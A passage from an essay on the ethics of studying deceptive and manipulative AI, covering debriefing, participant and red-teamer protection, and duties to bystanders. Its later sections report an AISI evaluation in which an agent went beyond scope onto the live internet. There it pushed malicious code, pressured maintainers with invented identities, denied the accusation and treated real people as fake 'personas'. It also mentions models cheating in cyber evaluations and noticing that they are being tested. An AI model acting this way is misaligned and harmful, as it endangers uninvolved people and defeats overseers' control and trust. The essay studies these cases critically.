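Those applications take a recruiter a few minutes, concern a public role and ask for nothing personal. The Reddit experiment drew people into discussing their convictions with someone who did not exist, and used guesses about the participants' ethnicity and politics to do so more effectively. The argument that criminals already use such methods supports studying the question, but it does not show that researchers had to do so on people who couldn't refuse.

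Covert studies on a forum are also less realistic than they look, because the researchers cannot check whether the members they interact with are adults, sincere or even human. They cannot easily find everyone afterwards. Once the study becomes public, members have reason to suspect every moving personal account, including true ones, and moderators have reason to turn away later researchers who ask for permission.

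A reasonable compromise would limit covert studies to brief, ordinary exchanges with no invented trauma, and require agreement from whoever runs the community. This would have ruled out the Zurich study, since the moderators say they would have refused. It would also prevent some useful research, but that loss seems acceptable while studies with consent can answer most of the same question.

### How to debrief someone

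The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to explain a deception as early as is feasible. That should preferably be when the person finishes taking part, and at the latest when data collection ends. The code also requires them to let participants withdraw their data. A good debriefing goes roughly like this:

1. Choose the moment. Researchers are tempted to wait until everyone has finished, because participants at one university talk to each other. That is tolerable for a fake coffee offer but not for a false friend or bad medical advice.
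2. Ask what the participant thought was happening. The answer may reveal a false belief that the researchers did not anticipate.
3. Say what was false, what was true and why the study needed the deception. Tell everyone, including the people who did not fall for it.
4. Correct each false belief separately, explain how the study produced it, and check that the correction has worked.
5. Offer to delete the participant's data without loss of pay. Someone who agreed to a "study on emails" has not yet decided whether researchers may keep a record of being fooled. This offer has to come before the researchers remove names, because afterwards they can't find the right record.
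6. Leave a written explanation and the name of someone to contact, since distress can appear later.

Correcting participants' beliefs requires telling them which information was untrue, not just that some of it was. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate AI answers to everyday questions, some about health, law or money. The researchers had deliberately made some of the answers false. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate on average, but people with a strong need for definite answers were worse at telling the false answers from the rest.

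Even a specific correction can fail. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, gave them invented scores, and then explained that the scores had nothing to do with performance. Students given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students given low scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how people can keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false, which is why step 4 includes explaining this process.

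Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky similarly found, in a 2020 meta-analysis of misinformation research, that corrections do not, on average, completely remove the influence of a false claim. However, in the 2026 experiment in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories, a corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the AI had just created, but a rating at the end of a session can't show whether a belief returns months later.

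Much of the effect also fades with time, but researchers shouldn't rely on time to remove all of it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable. A team that wants to measure how long persuasion lasts has a reason to postpone correction. That may be acceptable for a lawful opinion about British policy, but for a false claim about vaccines it would leave people misinformed for months.

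Participants who don't notice an attack may need debriefing the most. In the HAT-Lab study, those who missed the attacks often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards. Without an explanation, they would have left a study about dangerous agents more willing to rely on AI agents.

Learning the truth can also be unpleasant in itself. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked for a month with a chatbot without knowing its goals for each conversation. The researchers then revealed those goals in stages during interviews. Some participants felt more in control, while others were disenchanted. Researchers should still tell participants the truth, but they should do it in person and leave time for questions.

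### A debriefing after a fake bank call

A study might test whether people will read out a passcode to an AI voice that claims to be from their bank. The participants would have agreed to join a study of telephone habits in which the researchers might mislead them. The researchers would send the passcode themselves, and it would not give access to anything.

One participant, a seventy-year-old woman, reads it out. A human researcher calls her within minutes. A stranger has just lied to her on the phone, so she has no reason to believe the researcher, who therefore asks her to hang up and call the number on her copy of the consent form.

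When the participant calls back, the researcher first asks what she thought was going on and what she has done since. If she has frozen her card or alarmed her daughter, for example, the researcher helps her put that right. The researcher then explains that her bank did not call, nobody has touched her account, the voice was synthetic and the passcode was a dummy. The researcher also explains that the call worked by making her hurry, and that many careful people respond the same way. The researcher advises her never to read a passcode to a caller, and to ring the number on the back of her card if she is worried. Finally, the researcher asks her to say in her own words what she would do next time, to check whether she has understood the correction.

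She then decides whether the team may keep her result and the recording of her voice. She can have both deleted and still be paid.

Participants who hung up on the fake caller get the same explanation, because otherwise they may believe that a real criminal has their number. A week later, the researcher checks whether anyone has become too suspicious, since someone who now ignores every message from the bank could miss a genuine fraud alert.

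### Grading deception research by risk

Boards currently have no common scale for judging studies of deceptive AI. The European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems but largely exempts research. To fill this gap, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. The level depends on what the system could do, regardless of what the researchers intend.

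Reviewers would score a project on five things: how many of five ethical principles its misuse would violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on people who are less able to protect themselves. The worst score sets the project's level, so good scores on the other four cannot offset one serious danger. Each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

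| Level | Kind of research | Safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal risk, such as a deception in a game tutorial that the game reveals at once | Standard research practice and documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a bounded setting or with consent | Isolated code storage, access controls, publication guidelines |
| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Institutional oversight, built-in monitoring, and work on detecting and countering the deception alongside it |
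| 4 | Systems designed to evade detection or cause irreversible harm | Notice to regulators, outside security audits, limits on publication |

The rule about the worst score would be useful for a study like the one with older volunteers. A click on a harmless page is easy to undo, but criminals could use the same emails against older people, who are already frequent targets. The proposal would make reviewers consider that risk. Requiring countermeasures is also sensible, since a team that has built a convincing scam is well placed to work out how to detect one.

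The comparison with biosafety is weaker than it looks, because nobody can measure how much harm a persuasive chatbot could do as reliably as biologists can observe how a germ spreads and whether a treatment exists. Two boards could therefore easily give the same project different levels. When Starace and colleagues applied their scheme to eight cases, studies with more realistic deception tended to receive higher levels. Realism also makes these studies informative, so the most useful ones would face the heaviest restrictions.

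The levels also combine two dangers that need different remedies. Limits on access and publication protect the public from misuse of the system, but participants who were deceived need a debriefing. A board that adopted the scheme would still have to ask what participants had agreed to and what the researchers would tell them afterwards.

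## How are participants and hired testers kept from harm?

Participants may be hurt by a deception before they are debriefed, so researchers also need protections that work while the study is running. The right protections depend on the harm. For example, people who talk to a chatbot every day may become distressed or come to depend on it, and people who work in a laboratory may be injured or leave with knowledge that is dangerous to others.

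### Distress

Distress is most dangerous when participants are already unwell. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College had to plan for this in their 2025 trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot that provides psychotherapy. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 used the chatbot and 104 stayed on a waiting list. Therabot is a treatment, but in a security study of a manipulative chatbot, a vulnerable person could also write something desperate and get a bad answer.

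The researchers screened out people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. During the trial, staff read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate chatbot responses such as medical advice. When the software detected a possible crisis, it offered the participant a button for contacting emergency services or a crisis line.

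An adverse event is any harm that happens to a participant during a study, whether or not the study caused it. The Therabot trial had none, according to *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of another therapy chatbot. But with none among 106 people, the true rate could still be almost 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Staff also monitored the chatbot and intervened 28 times, so a team that copied the screening but left out the monitoring could not expect the same outcome.

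Screening removes the people whom a released chatbot would be most likely to harm, so a study that excludes suicidal people cannot show that the chatbot is safe for them.

A crisis procedure sets out who responds to a warning sign, how quickly, and how they reach the participant. In the student pilot, software flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up by a person, and staff also checked in with participants periodically. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes another pilot, in which 8% of participants set off an automatic alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none met their criteria for contacting the participant. At that rate, about 80 people in a study of 1,000 would set off alerts, some in the middle of the night, and the team would need enough staff to review them all.

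An online study also needs participants' phone numbers and locations, because a researcher in London can't send an ambulance to someone in Ohio without an address. Collecting these details conflicts with anonymity, so the team should explain the exception in the consent form and store contact details separately from the conversations.

Some chatbots detect a crisis by searching for keywords and then send an automatic message about emergency services. This method is simple, but it can miss someone who describes despair in unexpected words. It is hard to say how often such failures matter, because when a paper doesn't mention harm, readers can't tell whether none occurred or nobody recorded it. A review of therapy chatbots, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, found no serious adverse events that researchers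 attributed directly to a chatbot, but many of the studies it covered did not report on adverse events at all. An earlier review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Chatbots for Promoting Health Behavioral Changes*, found that only one of 15 studies did.

### Dependence and false beliefs

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured dependence on ChatGPT in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). An ethics board approved the experiment, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Everyone was supposed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people,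 emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

People who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less contact with others. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use beyond the daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have used it more. Still, a team that requires daily use should watch its heaviest users. It can repeat the dependence questionnaire every week and call anyone whose score or hours rise sharply.

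A daily time limit would protect participants more, but it would change the experiment, since the researchers most need to understand heavy use. One compromise is a limit far above typical use, which would affect few participants.

Ending the study can also hurt people who have become attached to the chatbot. Therabot's users reported a moderate bond with it, averaging about 3.6 on a five-point scale. Such a bond can help therapy work, but participants lose it when the researchers switch the chatbot off. Researchers should tell participants the end date at the start, remind them as it approaches, and give them a person to contact afterwards.

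Debriefing is the main protection against lasting false beliefs, but participants' false beliefs about what the chatbot can do are better prevented than corrected a month later. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* warns that people may treat an AI tool as a clinical authority, or turn to it instead of a professional in a crisis. In the student pilot, the researchers told users that the chatbot could not make a diagnosis, might make mistakes and was no substitute for emergency care.

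### Injury in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading AI models (77). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

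Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this difference could be due to chance. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect on the core tasks.

To imitate a novice working alone, the researchers gave participants no protocols and no instruction on the equipment, and let them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, which created a safety problem. Everyone still had to complete biosafety training, online and in person, before starting, and people who refused to follow the safety rules could not take part. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that trained safety officers watched participants continuously. An ethics board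 and a biosafety committee, which reviews work with biological materials, approved the study.

A safety officer who stops a participant from misusing a machine also teaches them something about using it, which slightly distorts the experiment's results. Researchers should accept this distortion and record each intervention so they can check later whether one group received more help than the other.

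The paper gives no count of accidents, injuries or other adverse events. With 153 novices each spending up to 156 hours in a laboratory, a few cuts and spills would be unsurprising. Publishing the number, even if it was zero, would help future teams decide how many safety officers they need.

Payment can also affect safety. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and told them they could leave and still be paid for the time they had spent. A completion bonus can still pressure someone to stay in a study that frightens them. Paying it in instalments would reduce that pressure while still rewarding attendance.

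### Dangerous knowledge

An uplift study on a dangerous task can harm the public if it teaches participants how to do it. Hong and colleagues reduced this risk by using harmless stand-ins: human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, a harmless strain of bacteria, and adeno-associated virus, which does not cause disease and cannot reproduce on its own. Active Site notes that this virus is also generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so participants practised individual steps without joining them into a complete process.

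These choices protect participants and neighbours from accidents. They do less to prevent misuse of the skills participants learn, some of which also apply to dangerous viruses, which is the reason for studying a harmless one. The published entry criteria cover age, availability, English, inexperience and willingness to follow the rules, but not what a participant might later do with the training. That seems acceptable here, since students learn similar techniques in ordinary university courses and few participants completed the core tasks. It would be less acceptable if the tasks were closer to real weapons work.

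The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so participants could use them only on the study's own devices and during laboratory hours. The researchers also added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, as their developers released them. A risk assessment done at the start may not hold for a model added later, so a team that plans to add models should repeat the assessment each time.

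Harmless substitutes are harder to find when the knowledge itself is dangerous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. In such studies, researchers can ask about harmless organisms or divide a sensitive procedure among participants so that no participant sees all of it. They also need to restrict access to the transcripts, which may contain the study's most dangerous answers.

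An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' study and authorised its publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One funder was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, so the board was not fully independent of the companies whose models were tested.

Future studies may be harder to make safe. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems and worked on the biology trial, wants researchers to study whether AI helps teams of experts with new weapon designs. It acknowledges that this would require more responsible oversight. Experts are much more likely than novices to succeed, and a new design may have no harmless equivalent. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so small groups would struggle to run an expert study with adequate safeguards.

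### Private conversations

Monitoring protects participants from some harms but intrudes on their privacy, because somebody has to read what they write. People may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a researcher. The consent form should therefore say who will read the messages, when, and what would lead a reader to contact the participant or anyone else.

Reading every message also becomes impractical in a large study. At ten seconds per message, the 300,000 messages in the OpenAI and MIT study would take more than 800 hours to read. Software can instead flag worrying conversations for a person to read, which keeps most participants' messages private but may miss a crisis. Reading every message is probably worth the loss of privacy in a study of people with depression, provided that they agree to it, but it isn't in a study about trip planning.

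The biology trial collected a lot of personal data, including chat logs, search histories and records of which applications people used. Because participants worked on the study's devices during study hours, this monitoring did not extend to their private phones or evenings. Each participant had a secret code for submitting samples and a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf", mainly to prevent assessors from knowing who had used AI. Codes like these also keep names out of everyday working records.

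### Deciding when to stop

Researchers are badly placed to decide when to stop their own study, since they may have spent a year preparing it and want a result. Medical researchers often give part of this job to a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who review results and adverse events during a trial and can recommend stopping it. The US National Institutes of Health requires such a board for multi-site trials of treatments that may put participants at risk. A small chatbot study could instead appoint one clinician with no stake in the result. This person must be able to pause the study without the lead researcher's permission.

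Events such as a suicide attempt or a serious injury should stop a study at once. Milder events should stop it only when they pass a set threshold, because some participants will have a bad week regardless of the study.

Suppose a team expects serious distress in 1% of participants and enrols 100 people. It expects one case but might see none, or several, by luck. If the 1% estimate is right, the probability of exactly *k* cases is

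$$P(k)=\binom{100}{k}\times 0.01^{k}\times 0.99^{100-k}$$

Under this estimate, the chance of no cases is 36.6%, of one case 37.0%, of two 18.5% and of three 6.1%, which leaves 1.8% for four or more. Four or more cases would therefore be unlikely if the estimate were correct, so pausing at four is defensible.

A rule that rarely pauses a safe study can still fail to pause a harmful one, as shown by repeating the calculation with other true rates of distress.

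| True rate of serious distress | Chance of four or more cases in 100 | Chance of three or more cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (as expected) | 2% | 8% |
| 2% | 14% | 32% |
| 3% | 35% | 58% |
| 5% | 74% | 88% |

If distress were three times as common as expected, a team that waited for four cases before pausing the study would pause only about a third of the time. Pausing at three cases would catch the problem more often but also cause more false alarms. When a pause lasts only a few days and the possible harm is severe, three may be the better choice.

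The calculation assumes that every participant has the same 1% risk and that one person's distress does not make another's more likely. These assumptions can fail if friends enrol together, or if an update to the chatbot upsets many people in the same week. Four cases would then be less surprising, but the team would still have to investigate the update. The calculation also assumes that the researchers defined serious distress beforehand and followed up all 100 people, since someone who drops out without saying why may be an uncounted case.

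The 1% figure itself may be wrong. If it came from a study of healthy students, it would be a poor guide to how often people with depression become distressed.

The team should pause as soon as the fourth case appears, without waiting for the hundredth participant. Pausing early does not increase the 1.8% chance of a false alarm, because a group with four early cases would still have at least four by the end. But if the team starts a new count for each group of 100, each count adds another chance of a false alarm, and the total chance over 500 participants is about 9%. A separate rule for the first few people is also sensible, since two cases among the first ten would happen by chance only 0.4% of the time.

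During the pause, the independent reviewer reads the cases and judges whether the AI contributed to them. A comparison group on the waiting list helps with this judgment, because the chatbot is a less likely cause if that group is just as distressed.

### Red teamers and content graders

Ethics review usually doesn't cover red teamers or the people who grade AI outputs, though they may spend months viewing far worse material than any participant sees.

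For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content moderators, data labellers and red teamers in 2023, and interviewed 22. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant watchfulness and moral injury, which is the guilt or shame that can follow acting against one's own values. One red teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers use language. Succeeding at red teaming could make people feel worse, because it meant they had made a model produce something vile.

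The survey's average results are less alarming. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and said that nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Longer exposure was correlated with worse sleep, at 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for consecutive hours per day, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This fits the idea that long stretches without a break do harm, although a survey can't show which came first.

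Zhang and colleagues recruited their 67 participants through companies and personal contacts, which probably left out people who had quit because the work upset them. Only nine of the participants did red teaming, too few for firm conclusions about that job.

Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect red teamers from stress. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character and showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. However, red teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks, so the work does not affect everyone in the same way.

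*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red teaming. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues later interviewed 22 practitioners for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), but the interviews did not fill this gap because they were mainly about how practitioners build and use collections of test prompts.

The simplest protection is to let people choose their topics. A worker in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggested asking new recruits what they are comfortable with and offering other assignments. This matters especially for people whose own group is the target of the offensive material. They may notice things that colleagues miss, but repeated insults can wear them down. Contractors who fear losing the next job will find it hard to say no, so the right to refuse must come with a guarantee of other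 work at the same pay.

Employers can rotate people between topics and limit consecutive hours. Pendse and colleagues recommend varied assignments, based on similar advice for social workers. Managers also have to change how they measure productivity. Several workers in the *AURA* interviews felt pressure to work long hours because their employers counted time or the volume of material reviewed.

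Another approach is to help red teamers separate themselves from the roles they play. Actors use routines to step out of character after a performance, and Pendse and colleagues suggest that red teamers do the same, for instance by keeping a separate username for attacks. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues that prepared prompts helped because somebody else had thought of them. But prepared prompts are less useful for finding new failures, so red teamers still need to write some of their own.

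Counselling is the most familiar protection, and the evidence for it is mixed. Everyone in the survey had access to professional support, and about 72% had used it, including five of the nine red teamers. Users rated its usefulness 3.9 out of 5. Pendse and colleagues cite a study of content moderators in which people who talked to colleagues, or had mental health services available, were less distressed, but those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. The most distressed people are also the most likely to seek counselling, so this result doesn't show that it fails.

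Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared their employer would find out what they said. An outside service with a written promise of confidentiality would address this. Confidentiality agreements should also state that workers may talk about how the job affects them, even if they can't disclose the flaws they found.

Higher pay is fair for unpleasant work, but it does not prevent distress and may lead people to continue when they should stop. Health insurance and paid breaks would help more directly. Pendse and colleagues describe a contract moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. OpenAI's guidance on outside red teamers mentions fair pay, mental health resources and informed consent, which are a reasonable minimum.

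Very few of these measures are supported by evidence from red teamers. Pendse and colleagues borrowed their proposals from other occupations and did not test them. Zhang and colleagues discussed their recommendations with 14 workers, which can show whether the ideas seem practical but not whether they reduce distress. Researchers have tested tools such as blurring, greyscale and muted sound on people who review images and video, but eight of the nine red teamers in the survey worked with text, which becomes unreadable when blurred.

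Properly testing whether limits on consecutive hours protect red teamers would not be difficult. With an ethics board's approval, a company could randomly assign red teamers to different limits and compare their sleep and distress after two months.

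## What is owed to people who never agreed to take part?

Participants and hired testers know that a test is going on, and most can refuse or leave, but bystanders can't. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to deceive software developers who had nothing to do with the test. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota deliberately deceived software developers to see whether they would accept flawed code. The rules on human research gave neither group of developers much protection.

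### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, in which AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that an agent tries to break into, for example to find a protected piece of data. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond what the evaluators had intended.

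Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These counts aren't a fair comparison of the models. As The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out, AISI's report does not establish that the two models faced the same conditions, and one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions.

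That agent searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise. It found an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project's name happened to match a word from the range's fictional setting, and the agent wrongly treated it as a route into the range. Over about 34 hours, the agent submitted malicious code and used invented identities to press the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve it. It also sent them files, some of them harmful.

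A member of the public found the code suspicious, opened it in an isolated environment and warned the maintainer. The agent publicly denied the accusation, but the maintainer rejected the code anyway. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but for a short time the agent could run commands inside the isolated environment of the person who gave the warning. The Hacker News reports that if the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have compromised other developers on the project and anyone who later downloaded the software.

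AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything. They needed it to download tools, and AISI wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access to a system. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave as intended. The actions were therefore "unsanctioned" in the sense that nobody had approved them, though AISI had not specifically forbidden them.

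In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also contributed by giving the agent the false impression that it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. But agents also went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed, so correcting the prompt would not have been enough.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* gives the time as 10:56. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

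Later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, as Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports. AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account a week later. GitHub suspended the agent's account, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left behind and tell the users it had interacted with. AISI says it contacted other affected parties too. It also searched its past evaluations for similar behaviour, about 40,000 of them according to The Hacker News.

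AISI's teams must now justify internet access for each evaluation. The institute is also introducing checks that a task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action before it happens. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* instead reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations without any internet access.

AISI also wanted METR, the non-profit evaluator, to review the incident independently. In August the two were still working out the scope, and by the autumn AISI was sharing the transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants any such investigation to examine which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether its training explains the behaviour. A review on behalf of bystanders would also check whether AISI had found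 everyone the agents contacted.

### Flawed patches for Linux

Linux is an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Developers email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers of its core, the kernel. Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor there, wanted to know whether an attacker could get a security flaw past the maintainers. In August 2020 they sent a few patches under invented names. Each appeared to fix a small fault but introduced another. The researchers said they told the maintainers about the flaws before anyone added a patch to the kernel.

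The university's IRB gave the researchers a letter stating that this was not human research. They explained that they had studied the patching process rather than individuals, and had collected no personal information. Wheeler (2021), a software-security specialist, objected that they had experimented on people without consent. He added that they had consulted the board only after the experiment, and that the board had approved it anyway.

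In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, banned all contributions from the University of Minnesota, according to MetaFilter's *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021). The immediate cause was a buggy patch, produced by an experimental tool and posted by another developer at the university, which led kernel developers to wrongly suspect that the deliberate attack was continuing. They began reversing the university's earlier patches, then dropped most of the reversals once they knew the full story. This account comes from the Linux news site LWN, as quoted by destinyland in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

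The University of Minnesota halted the research and the authors withdrew their paper. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department apologised for the "inappropriately designed" project and the extra work it had caused. Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting* reports that the university also counselled Lu on his mistakes, and that Professor Oakes, who spoke about the case for the university, was frustrated by what Linux leaders demanded before they would trust Minnesota's contributions again.

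The harm went beyond the maintainers who read the flawed patches. Other kernel developers had to recheck years of honest work, and people at the University of Minnesota who had no part in the study came under suspicion.

### Is the bystander a human subject?

AISI is a British government body, so the Common Rule does not bind it, but the rule's definition of a human subject is a useful test. The maintainers would count as human subjects if the evaluators had obtained information about them by interacting with them or intervening in their surroundings, and had then used or analysed that information.

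The evaluators neither wrote the messages nor chose the recipients, so it is debatable whether they interacted with anyone. But they started the agent and gave it the means to contact people. If letting an agent choose the recipients removed the researchers' responsibility, a team could avoid ethics review by doing so.

The claim is weakest on obtaining information *about* the maintainers. AISI was measuring how well a model could attack a network, and it learned how the maintainers responded only by accident. The Minnesota board had less excuse, because the researchers had written to reviewers to find out whether they would notice a planted flaw, which is a fact about each reviewer as well as about the process.

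The follow-up research makes the last condition harder to dismiss. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI rebuilt the most serious run from its transcripts, which contain information the agent had collected about real people. AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers would see the full text and that a larger group would get a version without the sensitive details. A board would ask for this kind of privacy safeguard. Even so, the researchers were studying the model, and much of what the agent had collected was already public.

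The definition of a human subject probably excludes the maintainers, but it would have included them if the study had used the same messages to measure how many strangers an agent can fool.

Other laws don't reliably fill the gap. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, but those terms mainly protect GitHub. Britain's law against unauthorised computer access generally requires that the accused knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at AISI chose these targets. A negligence claim is difficult for someone who has lost only time. Data protection law may give the maintainers rights over the information AISI holds about them, but that would be little help to someone whose computer an agent had damaged. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that clearer civil liability might help with failures in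 testing.

### Why they are owed something anyway

The moral case is roughly that the evaluators exposed strangers to a risk the strangers had not accepted. The evaluators could have foreseen a risk of that kind and avoided it with reasonable effort, and most of the benefit went to other people. Anyone who does this to strangers owes them protection beforehand and repair afterwards. This argument doesn't depend on the definition of a human subject, and the Menlo Report's principles support the same conclusion.

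The most disputed point is whether the outcome was foreseeable. AISI says it did not anticipate that agents would use their internet access against real people. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he thought AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the agents' open internet access and the missing filters.

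The record supports Willison. Limiting which websites the agents could reach had been on AISI's to-do list since April, but the institute had given priority to building harder ranges. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published a finding that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations, and OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had broken into another company during a test. By late July, it was known that an agent with a hard target, attack tools and an open connection might attack the wrong thing, although nobody could have been expected to predict the invented identities.

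Open-source maintainers are likely targets of AI-assisted attacks, so they do benefit when evaluators discover what agents can do. The Minnesota study could have helped Linux in the same way. But everyone who uses software shares that benefit, while the work of reading and rejecting malicious code fell on a few people, and many maintainers are unpaid. They might well have agreed to help if the researchers had asked.

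If the risk really had been unforeseeable, AISI would deserve less blame, and it might have had no duty to prevent the harm. But it would still have a duty to clean up and repair any damage, because it was running the agent and the maintainers had to deal with it.

### "Realistic tests serve the public, and nobody can ask everyone"

Evaluators can reply that the public needs to know what these systems do in the real world, and that asking permission from everyone on the internet is impossible. One reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued similarly that anyone could have sent the broken patches to Linux, including somebody with no university for maintainers to complain to. That is a good reason for maintainers to expect attacks, but it does not give a university permission to add to them.

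The claim about realism is stronger. AISI learned something from the July incident that it had not seen in its simulations, and people take a real attack more seriously than a simulated one. Simulations are also less reliable when a model is aware of being in one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it showed too much of this awareness for them to trust the results.

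But the live internet did not solve that problem. During the real incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and described them as part of the exercise. Evaluators who expose strangers to an agent to see how it treats real people may find that it describes them as fake in its reasoning.

AISI also did not need to involve strangers to measure what it set out to measure. The agents needed the internet to fetch tools, and fetching tools does not require write access to other people's projects. AISI later studied the attacks themselves without affecting anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues used software to produce the replies that websites and people would have sent, and built 100 further simulated scenarios to test eight models. They found the same kind of unsanctioned attack in models other than Mythos 5.

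A test should not reach people whom the evaluator can't ask for consent. Nobody can ask every road user near a self-driving car either, but an authority can at least set conditions on their behalf. An agent on the open internet can reach people in any country, including children and people in distress, and the evaluator can't screen them or be sure of finding them afterwards.

Sometimes asking one person is enough. The Minnesota researchers could have approached a senior kernel developer, who might have agreed to a trial without telling the reviewers and stopped any bad patch. Companies do much the same when management hires testers to send staff fake phishing emails. The reviewers would not have consented individually, so it would still have been sensible to ask them in general terms whether they minded occasional tests.

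### Practical duties

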